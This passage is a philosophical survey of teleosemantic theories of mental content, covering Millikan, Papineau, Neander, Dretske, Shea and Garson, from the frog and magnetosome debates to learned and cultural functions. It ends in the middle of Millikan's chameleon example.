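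Matching structures are easy to find, so Shea counts only those that a system uses. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards are higher up than snakes, so we could define a relation among the vervets' three alarm calls that matches "higher than". But the monkeys don't compare the calls, and the relation among the calls makes no difference to what they do. A structural correspondence gives rise to content only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relation among its own states and the matching relation in the world matters to its tasks.

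Unlike Millikan and Papineau, Shea doesn't need to divide a system into producers and consumers. This is an advantage for explaining brains, where one signal often feeds many processes that also feed back into one another.

### What the five theories share

All five theories use functions to explain the difference between correct and incorrect representation, and they identify those functions mainly by their history. According to all five, a signal's present causes don't determine its content. If a laboratory frog had snapped only at pellets all its life, the content of its signal would still depend on what happened to earlier frogs, at least if the frog's own learning hadn't given the signal a new function.

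The five theories differ over which part of a signal's history fixes its content. Dretske and Neander look at what the signal was supposed to detect, while Millikan and Papineau look at what had to be true for the resulting behavior to succeed. Shea uses both, since a correlation counts only if it explains success. This is why, when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, Neander counts its signal as true and Millikan, Papineau and Shea count it as false.

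### Democracy, quarks and unicorns

People think about many things that frogs don't, including democracy, quarks and unicorns. Christopher Peacocke and others have argued that teleosemantics can't explain such thoughts even in principle. It may work for food, shelter and mates, which affect whether an animal survives and reproduces. But unicorns don't exist, so they can't have helped anyone to survive. Quarks are everywhere, so no creature ever gained an advantage by responding only when quarks were present.

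The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most serious objection to teleological theories and also the hardest to assess. No other naturalistic theory has clearly explained how we think about democracy either, so the objection doesn't obviously favor a rival. Most teleological theories also allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so they can appeal to more than the functions involved in finding food and mates.

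The common reply about unicorns, that we build thoughts of them out of simpler ones, may apply more widely. Papineau needs something like this for desires as well as beliefs. Someone might want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, though that desire has no history of selection. People also want sunny weather, though wanting it has never made the weather sunny. Papineau can answer that concepts get their contents from their role in basic beliefs and desires, and that we can then combine them in new ways.

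This seems right for unicorns, but it is harder to apply to democracy. We would have to say which simpler concepts make up the concept of democracy, and W. V. Quine doubted that there is a principled line between what belongs to a word's meaning and what people merely believe about the thing. If he was right, there may be no principled way to decide whether the concept of democracy includes everyone being able to vote, or whether that is just something most of us believe about democracies. Saul Kripke also pointed out that people can think about a thing while being wrong or ignorant about it. Someone who believes that whales are fish is still thinking about whales, so "large fish that spouts water" can't be what gives the concept its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both difficulties, and adds that it is debatable whether even some of the simplest representations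 could be about things that don't exist. Millikan's rule seems to prevent a signal as simple as the frog's from being about something that never existed, because if a correspondence with C explains the past success of the signal's consumers, C must sometimes have been there.

Millikan has a different account of many concepts, on which your beliefs about a thing don't determine whether your concept applies to it. We are born with mechanisms for learning to recognize things of certain general kinds, such as faces or species of animal. A mechanism that evolved for learning to recognize individual faces can acquire the purpose of recognizing your neighbor's, even though evolution didn't equip anyone to recognize your neighbor in particular. The resulting concept is of your neighbor even if you are wrong about nearly everything else about them. The account is plausible for faces because recognizing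 people mattered to our ancestors, and it could work the same way for whales. It is much harder to say what innate mechanism would have the purpose of learning to recognize democracies or quarks.

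## When functions leave content undecided

Frogs' visual systems spread partly because they responded to small, dark, moving things and partly because those things were often food. A description of the frog's signal's function could use either fact, and the two descriptions give the signal different contents. Philosophers call this functional indeterminacy, but they use the name for three different problems, and a theory that solves one may still have trouble with another.

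### Magnetic north or oxygen-poor water

Some marine bacteria thrive only where there is little or no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads down toward the mud, where there is little oxygen, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria upward to their death. Dretske seemed to have found in these bacteria what he was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

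Whether this is a mistake depends on how we describe the magnetosome's function. If its function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-poor water, then the bar magnet makes it misrepresent. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, then it is accurate, even though the bacterium dies. Ancestral magnetosomes indicated the water by indicating the field, so selection couldn't favor them for indicating the water without also favoring them for indicating the field. This is the problem of distal content, which arises because a state that carries information about something in the world also carries information about whatever lies between that thing and the state.

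According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem of deciding what a magnetosome represents also arises when you see a chair across the room. Your visual state carries information about the chair, the light from the chair and the pattern on your retinas. But you see a solid object some distance away, which is why you try to sit on it. We might not mind leaving the magnetosome's content open, but a theory of content has to explain why your visual state is about the chair and not the light. The same question arises for a language model trained only on text, whose states might represent the things described or only the words.

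Giving the bacteria a second way to find oxygen-poor water wouldn't solve the problem. If they could also detect it by dim light, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with determinate content. For example, an animal might learn to recognize water by its glint, then by its sound, then by the smell of wet ground. Because it can always add another cue, there is no complete list of cues for its water signal to be about, and what the cues have in common is the water.

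Barry Loewer objected that an animal's learning ends at death, when the list of cues is complete, so the signal could have been about the items on that list all along. Dretske might reply that we should also count the cues the animal could have learned, but Loewer is not sure this works. It would bring back the kind of merely possible case that caused trouble for Dretske's theory of the learning period. A trainer could presumably have taught the animal to produce its water signal in response to something unrelated to water, and we would need a reason not to count that cue.

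The learning requirement also seems to deny determinate content to perceptual states that an animal produces without learning to. By 1988 Dretske had apparently stopped requiring learning for content in general, though he still required it for content that explains behavior. That left him without an explanation of how innate detectors could have determinate content.

Neander's means-end condition doesn't depend on learning. It gives a plausible answer for chairs, since the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the chair. But it doesn't yield the mistake about oxygen that Dretske was looking for, because oxygen-poor water has no effect on a magnetosome. If a magnetosome counts as a sensor, then on Neander's theory it probably represents the direction of the earth's magnetic field. The bar magnet would then cause a mistake about the direction of that field rather than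 about oxygen.

Some critics doubt that the means-end condition fits the rest of Neander's theory. Peter Schulte thinks it fits, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imagined cases and perhaps in real cases of smell.

Millikan's theory easily yields the result that the magnetosome represents the direction of less oxygen, because the mechanisms that use it do their job only if it points that way. It is less clear that her theory excludes nearer causes from the content. Food is no use to a frog that can't detect it, and in the past frogs detected food only when light from it reached their eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore raises the question of whether the light is also among the conditions that explain the frog's success.

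### Properties that always occur together

Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's habitat every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Fodor argues that snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have helped frogs just as much as snapping at flies, so natural selection gives us no reason to prefer one description of what the frog's detector represents to the other. The choice matters because a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken only if its detector represents flies. And if the content depends on which description we choose, our explanation of it still appeals to minds.

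The usual reply is that selection for a property depends on its effects, so two properties can always occur together even though only one is selected for. Hearts, for example, were selected for pumping blood, not for the thumping that accompanies it. Similarly, suppose every fly in the frog's habitat had a faint smell that didn't affect whether frogs could catch or digest it. Selection would not have favored frogs for catching things with that smell, even though everything they caught had it. Most philosophers have accepted this point.

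Fodor then turned to harder cases, in which two properties always occur together. A triangular figure has three angles and a trilateral figure has three sides. As a matter of logic, a closed figure with straight sides is either both or neither. Fodor also assumes that, by a law of nature, all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys. We can think about either member of each pair without thinking about the other, but Fodor claims that no history of selection could distinguish them.

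The reply depends on whether the two properties have different effects. Having a heart and having a kidney clearly do. A mechanism could respond to heartbeats without responding to anything that kidneys do, and selection can't favor a mechanism for a sensitivity it lacks. Being triangular and being trilateral may have the same effects. If so, on some theories of properties they are a single property, and the thoughts differ only in how they represent it. One thought might include the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side.

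This reply concedes something to Fodor. A student can know that a figure has three sides before realizing that it has three angles, and a history of selection may not capture that difference. But most teleosemantic theories are meant to explain only what a representation refers to, so the difference can be left to an account of how people combine and use their concepts.

Fodor eventually extended his objection to the idea of selection for a property. That argument seems to prove too much, since it would also prevent biologists from saying that the heart was selected for pumping blood rather than for making a thumping sound.

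### A chain of useful effects

Selection for a property separates causes from byproducts, but it doesn't choose among several causes. Neander showed this in 1995 with an imagined population of antelopes. A gene changes the shape of their hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the gene spreads because of what follows:

1. The antelopes take up more oxygen.
2. They can therefore move to higher ground.
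3. They find richer pasture there in summer.
4. They are better fed, so they resist disease, escape predators and attract mates more easily.
5. They are more likely to survive and reproduce.

Each of these effects helped the gene spread, unlike a byproduct such as thumping, so the new hemoglobin seems to have the function of producing all of them.

The frog's detector has a similar history. Its response to small, dark, moving things helped frogs catch them, which fed the frogs and helped them survive. The problem here doesn't depend on Fodor's assumption that the properties always occur together. Even if many small, dark, moving things were drifting seeds, both the look of the prey and its food value would have helped the detector spread. This makes the problem more serious than Fodor's, because pointing out that selection is causal does not solve it.

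Neander calls contents near the start of such a chain "low" and contents near the end "high". "Something small, dark and moving" is a low content for the frog's signal, and "frog food" is a high one. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, uses an analysis by Manolo Martínez to explain that a higher content makes a signal less likely to be true but makes a true signal worth more. Suppose that small, dark, moving things cause 98 out of 100 signals and that 60 of those things are food. Then 98 of the signals are true with the low content and only 60 with the high one, but each of those 60 offers the frog a meal.

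Some philosophers have looked for a content that avoids the choice. Nicholas Agar includes both ends of the chain in the content, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez proposes that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why the useful properties tend to occur together, something like "fly". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts can't solve the problem and offers an "explanation-based" theory instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Artiga's proposal combines Martínez's approach with Millikan's and also favors "fly".

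Papineau appeals to specific functions to stop the chain at catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the specific function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, given that no other system in the frog has the job of avoiding poisonous ones. Papineau left out digestion because other systems take care of it, and that reason doesn't apply to poison.

A theory can also assign a signal a definite content without finding a single correct function. Neander's rule excludes food value from the content of the frog's signal, and Millikan's excludes mere darkness and movement. Both rules give a definite content, so we need cases that show which rule gives the right one.

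### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented such a case in 1992. The kimu are color-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

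Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B means that something red is there. But on Millikan's theory, B means something like "fewer snorf this way", because climbing the hill helped the kimu only when it took them away from snorf. Pietroski replies that the kimu would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. A kimu today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

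Millikan accepts the result and says that a state need not represent what causes it. A tortoise can think "chow this way" even though nothing can look nutritious as such. Carolyn Price adds that we attribute thoughts to creatures to make sense of what they do, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red is. But many people climb hills to see the sunrise. Price's reading also makes the kimu's behavior around the flag look like a strange blind spot, whereas we would expect it if they simply want to see red.

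Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants. The absence of snorfs doesn't cause B, so selection can't have favored the mechanism because it responded to that absence. B is about red, and it is false when something that isn't red causes it.

The kimu are a better objection to Millikan than the frog is. When a frog catches a fly, the small, dark thing it sees is also what feeds it, so it isn't strange to say that the frog represents its prey as food. The kimu's red flowers, by contrast, only happen to grow where the snorf don't hunt. Still, Millikan's tortoise example raises a real difficulty for causal theories, which have to explain how anyone can represent what lies behind a thing's appearance.

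### Evidence from vision science and animal behavior

Intuitions about invented creatures are limited evidence, so both sides have also appealed to science. Neander and Schulte argue that, on standard theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features first and its less visible properties only later. Benefit-based theories don't fit that order, because they imply that a simple visual system may represent only the useful hidden property.

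In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Withrington looks instead at how biologists explain animal behavior. Common marmosets, which are small monkeys, give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. When researchers play a recording of it, other marmosets search for insects where they have found them before. The researchers say the call signals insect food. Insects matter to marmosets largely as a source of protein, so Withrington argues that under a purely benefit-based theory, the call would mean that protein is available, even though marmosets can't recognize protein.

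Vervet alarm calls raise a similar problem. A leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed is no immediate danger, so running into the trees helps only when the leopard is hunting for itself or its young. The benefit-based rule therefore implies that the call means "leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed", but no biologist interprets it that way. (Neander had made the same point about male hoverflies, which by this rule would misrepresent whenever they chased an infertile female.) Millikan could reply, as she does about infected flies, that the animals have no signs of the property to respond to. But the calls did correlate with hungry leopards on the occasions that explain why the alarm system spread, so Withrington thinks Millikan needs a stronger, causal notion of sensitivity.

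Withrington combines the two approaches, proposing that a signal represents a condition only if that condition made the response to the signal beneficial and is one of the signal's normal causes. Insects meet both requirements, but protein fails the second.

Withrington doesn't agree with Neander about the frog, however. The biologists whose work Neander and Schulte cite describe frogs and toads as recognizing prey by its small size and movement. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a bit of dangled meat can fool a frog. If the frog's signal meant "food" or "something small, dark and moving", the frog would be right about the meat, which is both. The frog is mistaken only if the signal means something like "prey animal".

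This argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the word "fool". Biologists don't usually choose between "prey" and "food" with theories of content in mind, and one researcher Withrington cites writes of how frogs recognize "food" and then explains this as the discrimination of prey. Biologists' descriptions are good evidence against contents like "hungry leopard", which play no part in their explanations, but weaker evidence for choosing among contents that would explain an animal's behavior about equally well.

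### Accepting indeterminate content

Perhaps there is no fact about which of these contents the frog's signal has. Daniel Dennett held in 1995 that this kind of indeterminacy is harmless. In 1998 Papineau took a similar view of creatures without beliefs and desires, though he later gave it up. It isn't obvious that frogs belong in that group, since they have states that carry information and states that motivate them, even if the two are less distinct than they are in us.

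Bergman gives the most developed defense. Some kinds of indeterminacy would be fatal to a theory of content. Saul Kripke argued that a person's past uses of a word fit endlessly many rules for its future use, just as endlessly many curves pass through any finite set of points. If nothing else fixed the rule, the word could mean anything. Vagueness is much milder. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it is still wrong to call someone with a full head of hair bald, and we communicate well with the word. Bergman argues that the frog's signal is more like "bald". It might mean "fly", "food" or "something small, dark and moving", but it can't mean "helicopter". If a sentence were indeterminate in the same way, a frog that understood it would still know where to strike.

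Bergman later became more doubtful about the comparison, concluding in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) that vagueness is probably a different kind of phenomenon. Bergman instead asks whether an indeterminate theory can do what we want from any theory of content. A theory of content should account for the contents we ordinarily attribute and explain how content sets a standard of correctness, makes sense of behavior and goes along with information about the world.

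The standard of correctness looks like the hardest of these to secure. Suppose the signal has all three contents at once, which is how Bergman prefers to understand indeterminacy. The signal is then true on all three when a fly passes, and false on all three when a frog with a damaged thalamus lunges at an experimenter's hand. When a pellet passes, it is true on one and false on the other two, and there is no further question about whether the frog is really mistaken. The theory therefore still allows for clear errors, but it doesn't determine whether the pellet case, which philosophers have argued about most, is one of them.

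Bergman's positive argument starts from the fact that philosophers can't even agree on which content a good theory should give the frog's signal. Bergman suggests that the best explanation is that they are noticing different properties of the signal. Those who say "food" are thinking of what makes sense of the frog's behavior, and those who say "something small, dark and moving" are thinking of what the frog can tell apart. On this view, both properties are real, and nothing requires us to call just one of them the content. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no answer. Withrington looks to biology for independent evidence that could settle the question, and if that succeeded, Bergman's argument would lose much of its force.

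Human thought is harder to treat this way. Rosenberg (2013) says that "indeterminacy rules" about the nature of mental states, and thinks that accepting this would free neuroscience from demands it could never meet. Most defenders of teleosemantics want to avoid that conclusion. You can believe that there is something small, dark and moving on the windowsill while doubting that it is a fly, and you can be sure that it is a fly without thinking of it as food. A theory that couldn't distinguish these beliefs would leave out differences we rely on to explain what people do.

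Bergman argues that beliefs needn't share this indeterminacy, because even a simple teleosemantic theory gives determinate contents to representations used in inference. We do at least differ from the frog in a relevant way. Your belief that the thing is a fly can lead you to conclude that it is an insect and that it laid the eggs on the meat, while your belief that it is small and dark supports neither conclusion. The frog has only one signal for all three candidate contents and uses it to aim its tongue.

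## Learning, neural selection and cultural selection as sources of functions

A frog's signal can get its content from what similar signals did for earlier frogs, but your concept of a traffic light can't, because none of your distant ancestors survived by recognizing traffic lights. Kingsbury (2008) points out in *Learning and Selection* that natural selection also can't have favored beliefs about newly discovered things, such as protons.

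Some learned concepts, such as democracy, are hard to build out of simpler ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that learned concepts may need functions that come from a kind of selection other than natural selection. The main candidates are conditioning, competition among the connections in a developing brain, and the spread of customs and words. For each, we need to know what varies, what survives, and whether it survives because of its effects.

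### Recruitment by conditioning

Suppose a tone sometimes sounds in a rat's cage, and pressing a lever brings food only while it sounds. The tone puts part of the rat's brain into a state, N, which at first has no particular effect on what the rat does. After some rewarded presses, N starts to make the rat press the lever. In Dretske's terms, conditioning has recruited N to cause that movement because N indicates the tone. N thereby acquires the function of indicating the tone, and if N later occurs without the tone, it misrepresents.

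The variation here is in which inner states cause which movements. A link persists if its inner state occurs when the movement brings a reward. If N had occurred at random, pressing the lever in response to it would rarely have brought food, and the link would have faded.

Dretske continued to require learning for content that explains behavior, partly because innate and learned responses have different explanations. What a state indicated to an animal's ancestors can explain why the animal has an innate reflex. If the response is learned, though, the animal now acts as it does because of what the state has indicated to it during its own life.

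As with the frog, Dretske's strict definition of indication is a problem, because it rules out mistakes while the rat is still learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor questioned whether real learning meets this condition, since the same states misrepresent things later. Shea's weaker requirement would allow mistakes from the start.

Conditioning at least looks like selection. A pigeon in a box with a button that releases food first scratches the floor and pecks at all sorts of things, but gradually it pecks the button more often. Millikan treats the later pecks as copies of the earlier ones. Kingsbury considers the objection that one peck doesn't produce the next, because a lasting state of the pigeon produces both. Similarly, bone marrow makes one red blood cell after another, but the later cells aren't copies of the earlier ones. However, a mother's heart doesn't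 directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions. Kingsbury therefore allows that conditioning may well be selection.

Much human learning isn't conditioning. If you read that Paris is the capital of France, you can come to believe it without first trying out the belief that London is, and without any reward. Papineau once suggested that a child learns to apply "blue" because adults approve when the child gets it right. Kingsbury replies that infants can tell colors apart at four months, long before anyone can correct their speech, and that children learn words well without this kind of feedback.

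### Competition among synapses

A synapse is a junction where a neuron passes signals to another cell. When a rat is born, several neurons have synapses on each of its muscle fibers. These synapses compete for a single place, and two weeks later only one neuron still has a synapse on each fiber.

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) also discusses an experiment that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel carried out on kittens in the 1960s. Normally, most neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most of them come to respond only to the open eye, even after the cover comes off. Active synapses must displace inactive ones, because when both eyes are covered, the neurons keep responding to both, which wouldn't happen if synapses simply withered from lack of use.

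The winning synapses survive because they carry visual information, so carrying it seems to be their function. But synapses don't have offspring, and on traditional selected-effects theories, only things that belong to a line of copies have direct proper functions. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary and proposes a generalized selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. "Differential retention" means that some members last longer than others.

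Garson argues that the generalized theory has every feature that made the traditional theory attractive. It lets us say that a neuron in the kitten's cortex has synapses only from the open eye because those synapses carried visual information. It also distinguishes this effect from accidental ones and allows a synapse to keep its function after losing the ability to perform it. Anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons therefore has the same reasons to accept the generalized one.

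Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, disagrees, arguing that functions based on persistence alone explain less than those based on reproduction and so are marginal cases at best. This argument has some merit, since a synapse's survival explains why that synapse is still there, while the success of striped zebras explains why there are new zebras with stripes.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain develops through competition. Some synapses form by Hebb's rule, under which neurons that are often active together become more strongly connected. The rule strengthens a connection whether or not it does anything useful, so Garson holds that the rule creates no new functions by itself.

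### Traditions and word forms

Culture differs from neural selection because it does involve copying, though not the copying of genes. As Roloff explains, Millikan counts B as a copy of A in some respect if B is like A in that respect because A caused it to be, so that B would have been different if A had been. A photocopy reproduces the marks on the original page in this sense. Your left arm isn't a copy of your parents' left arms, because you would still have been born with one if both of them had lost theirs in childhood. (It has a function anyway, because copied genes produced it.)

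Words pass this test. You use the sound "salt" because the people around you did, and you would have learned a different sound if they had used one. Forms of words vary, and speakers repeat the ones that get results. Garson describes an example of Millikan's in which the phrase "pass the salt" may have the function of getting the hearer to pass the salt, and keeps this function when a speaker uses it sarcastically.

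People repeat a request for salt because they want the salt and believe that asking will help. Explaining the content of those wants and beliefs by the functions of words would therefore be circular. Cultural selection that works through people's thoughts can create new functions only once creatures with thoughts exist.

Some traditions don't depend on anyone's thoughts in this way. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb describe black rats in Israel's pine forests that feed on the seeds in pine cones. Getting at the seeds takes more energy than they provide unless a rat strips the scales in the right order, and young rats learn to do this by taking over cones that their mothers have partly stripped. The technique spreads because families that have it can live in the forest. So its function is to get at the seeds, even though rats that have the technique need not differ genetically from rats that lack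 it.

Matteo Mameli argued in 2004 that natural selection can act on non-genetic inherited differences just as it acts on genetic ones. He imagines butterflies that lay their eggs on whatever kind of plant they themselves hatched on. If one lays on a better plant by accident, its descendants will keep using that plant and may outnumber the rest, without any change in their genes. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, likewise see no principled reason to exclude traits that parents reliably pass on without genes.

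Some cultural items may acquire functions without being copied. Garson suggests that a social institution could acquire a function by outlasting its rivals, as might parts of ecosystems. Dussault and Bouchard, in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, agree that the generalized theory avoids some of the traditional theory's difficulties with ecosystems. However, they prefer an account that bases a part's function on its tendency to help the system persist.

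### From new functions to new contents

A new function doesn't automatically bring a new content with it. Garson and Papineau show how it could with a simplified example:

1. A rat enters a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron in its brain responds to red things and another to blue things. Both have synapses on a third neuron, which makes the rat try to eat.
2. The rat comes across a red thing. The first synapse becomes active, and the rat gets food.
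3. The rat comes across a blue thing. The second synapse becomes active, and the rat bites into something inedible.
4. As a result, the first synapse survives and the second disappears.

On the generalized theory, the surviving synapse has the function of causing the rat to feed when something red is there. Given that function, the synapse's activity represents something edible on Millikan's or Papineau's theory of content, because feeding succeeds only if the thing is edible, and something red on Neander's. The same reasoning applies to whole pathways and groups of synapses, which are more realistic candidates than a single synapse.

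There is some evidence that brains work like this. Rats will vigorously stimulate neurons in their own midbrains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons fire in a burst when a reward is unexpected. Garson and Papineau think it plausible that the dopamine then strengthens the synapses that were active in producing the rewarded behavior, at the expense of others, though they admit this step is less well understood.

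The example shows that a new state can acquire content, but it shows less clearly that the content can lack an evolutionary precedent. Rats have always needed to represent edible things, and this rat's ancestors may well have responded to red ones. The rat with the lever is a better case of new content, because its response to the tone succeeds only if the lever will now deliver food. On Papineau's theory, N therefore represents that condition, which no wild rat ever faced.

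Rosa Cao objects to attributing such content to a single synapse. A neuron has access to little beyond the activity of its neighbors, so its input could at most carry information about how much of a chemical messenger has reached it. Garson and Papineau reply that this objection assumes content must concern a signal's nearest cause. If a feeding routine uses the signal, it needs food to do its job, however little the individual neuron can detect.

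A rat's feeding signal is still much simpler than a concept. Garson and Papineau turn to Millikan's "unitrackers", which are mechanisms for recognizing things, and to her proposal that we keep or discard them according to whether they lead us into contradictions. Someone whose unitracker responds to both cotton candy and fiberglass insulation might taste the cotton candy and judge that the stuff is sweet, then taste the fiberglass and judge that it isn't. The contradiction would lead them to abandon the unitracker or split it in two.

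This might help explain concepts such as that of a quark, since evolution need not have prepared us to recognize quarks in particular. But it is only part of an explanation. The test requires judgments that can contradict each other, so the person must already be able to represent sweetness and to deny that something is sweet.

Kingsbury raises a further problem about moving from concepts to beliefs. Suppose the blade, handle and cog of a can opener each had a function in some other device and came together by accident. The result would open cans, but opening cans wouldn't be its function. Likewise, a belief doesn't acquire a function just because its concepts have functions. Kingsbury allows that the belief could still have content, because a belief's content does depend on the contents of its concepts. This seems to be enough for a theory of content, provided the theory doesn't require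 every belief to have a function of its own.

### Are learned functions only inherited from the learning mechanism?

A more conservative explanation traces these functions to natural selection, which gave us learning mechanisms whose function is to produce states that fit our behavior to our surroundings. On Millikan's view, a learned state can have a derived proper function, which it gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. The rat's synapse would then have the function of causing the rat to eat red things because an evolved mechanism produced it for that purpose. Its competition with the other synapse would be only the means by which the mechanism produced it.

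For some cases, Garson and Papineau themselves need to explain a learned function by appeal to an evolved learning mechanism. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food comes to expect food at the sound of the bell, even if nothing it does affects whether the food arrives. No effect of the new connection is rewarded, so there is no selection among effects. They accept that the connection represents that food will follow the bell, and that it gets its function from the evolved learning mechanism.

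If derived functions can explain what the dog learns, we may not need anything else to explain what the rat learns. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson himself concedes they might be enough. Garson and Papineau reply that learned states can have new contents on either view, which is all their solution requires. They still see no reason why selection among genes should create functions directly while selection among synapses can't.

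Separating the two views requires a case in which selection favors something that the evolved mechanism isn't supposed to produce, and Garson and Papineau propose drug addiction. Normally, dopamine reinforces behavior that has led to something biologically rewarding, such as food. Cocaine releases dopamine directly, so it reinforces whatever the person did to get the drug. They think it natural to say that the resulting behavior has the function of getting cocaine. But this function can't come from the normal learning mechanism, whose own function is to produce behavior that brings real rewards.

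A defender of derived functions could answer that the behavior has no function, and that the drug merely interferes with a mechanism that evolved for something else. But people addicted to cocaine plainly want it, and on Papineau's theory a desire gets its content from its function. The defender would have to find a suitable function in the learning mechanism, perhaps producing desires for whatever releases dopamine. The example therefore gives some support to Garson and Papineau, though it isn't decisive.

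It also means that functions can conflict. Evolution might give the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food, while learning might give it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts this and notes that the traditional theory allows conflicts too. In water striders, for example, selection among individuals may favor sexual aggression while selection among groups opposes it.

### Rocks on a beach

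Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so eventually only the hard rocks on a beach are left. If a trait has a function whenever it helps something outlast others, then the hardness of a rock has the function of resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Kingsbury concludes that this is mere sorting, and that selection requires repeated rounds of copying.

Garson agrees that the rocks have no functions but thinks his theory can exclude them without requiring copying, because selection takes place within a population whose members affect one another's chances. Synapses survive at one another's expense, but rocks on a beach don't form such a population, since each erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the rest.

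Neander replied with the example of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves, so that the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that each member of a population must affect many of the others. In a pyramid of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives the pile a score of 0.4. Garson suggested that a population might need a score well above 0.5, but admitted that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where each one can hit all the others.

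In 2024 Garson conceded that his earlier definition included such cases and that the appeal to populations had seemed ad hoc. His new definition draws on Peter Schulte's observation that a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down a soft one. It requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. This excludes the tumbler, because rocks that hit each other don't use up anything they both need.

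Garson's new definition may not exclude every collection of rocks. Suppose a beach has a few sheltered crevices, and flat rocks slide into them and keep round ones out. The flat rocks last longer because they take up the limited shelter. By the new definition, their flatness seems to have the function of getting them into crevices. Garson could deny that rocks "use" the shelter, but would then have to explain what using something is without appealing to functions or purposes.

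Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, objects that the idea of selection doesn't require members of a population to interact, as Garson claims they must. Biologists define populations in several ways, and some speak of selection between two strains of bacteria that grow at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Garson replies that functions must not depend on anyone's interests, and that interactions are real in a way that lines on a map are not. This is a good reason not to let biologists draw the boundaries of a population wherever they like, but it isn't a reason to require shared resources in particular, since rocks that grind against each other really interact too. Garson's definition also appears to rule out some functions we would expect to find. If an enzyme makes one of the two strains grow faster, for example, speeding up growth should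 be a function of the enzyme.

The requirement that members of a population be of the same type also has problems. Without it, two species that compete for the same food would form a single population, but *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the requirement does not solve this problem.

Garson's latest definition excludes the rocks in Kingsbury's example, but it still looks partly ad hoc. Requiring copying instead wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, since they grow, break apart and pass on their structure. Yet we don't think a crystal malfunctions if it fails to split. Both theories therefore need a further condition to exclude unwanted functions.

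Bourrat would rather accept that the rocks have functions but call those functions uninteresting. Where things merely persist, a useful change can't spread by multiplying, so improvements don't accumulate into anything as complex as an eye. Garson and Papineau also consider making such accumulation a requirement for functions. In zebrafish, a nerve fiber that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches, which could then compete for other places. But the winning synapse on a rat's muscle fiber typically doesn't compete again, and they still want to say that it has a function.

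### Selection without reproduction or genes

If Garson is right, a thing can have a function without having been copied from anything and without genes playing any part in its selection. It only needs to have outlasted its competitors because of something it did. All the clear examples are in living things, but the definition doesn't require this. The connections in an artificial neural network don't reproduce, but on Garson's theory this doesn't prevent them from having functions. It is still an open question whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts them during training, makes them compete.

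On the rival view, a learned state has a function only if the mechanism that produced it already had one. Rats and people meet this requirement because evolution gave their learning mechanisms functions. It matters mainly for a learner that didn't evolve, whose states would have to get their functions from its builder or have none.

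## Functions derived from makers, mechanisms and public language

On Millikan's theory, only copies of earlier things have direct proper functions. But something new, such as a concept nobody has had before or the first machine of its kind, can have a derived one. Millikan's 1989 definition says, roughly, that an item has F as a derived proper function if it is the product of a device that had the function of bringing about F and that normally does so by producing an item like this one.

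### A skin pattern that no ancestor showed

Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a cushion with green and orange squares, and its skin turns to green and orange squares, which no chameleon's skin has ever done. Suppose also that chameleons change color to hide from predators. (Roloff notes that real chameleons may also do it to signal to one another.) Selection can't have favored this pattern, because it has only just appeared. Millikan's theory still gives it a function, in three steps:

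1. Past chameleons survived because a mechanism in their skin matched its color to whatever they were sitting on. The mechanism's direct function is therefore to produce a relation, namely sameness of color between skin and background. Millikan calls this a relational proper function.
2. This chameleon is on the cushion, so its mechanism now has the function of producing green and orange squares. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function. The mechanism loses it when the chameleon moves to a leaf.
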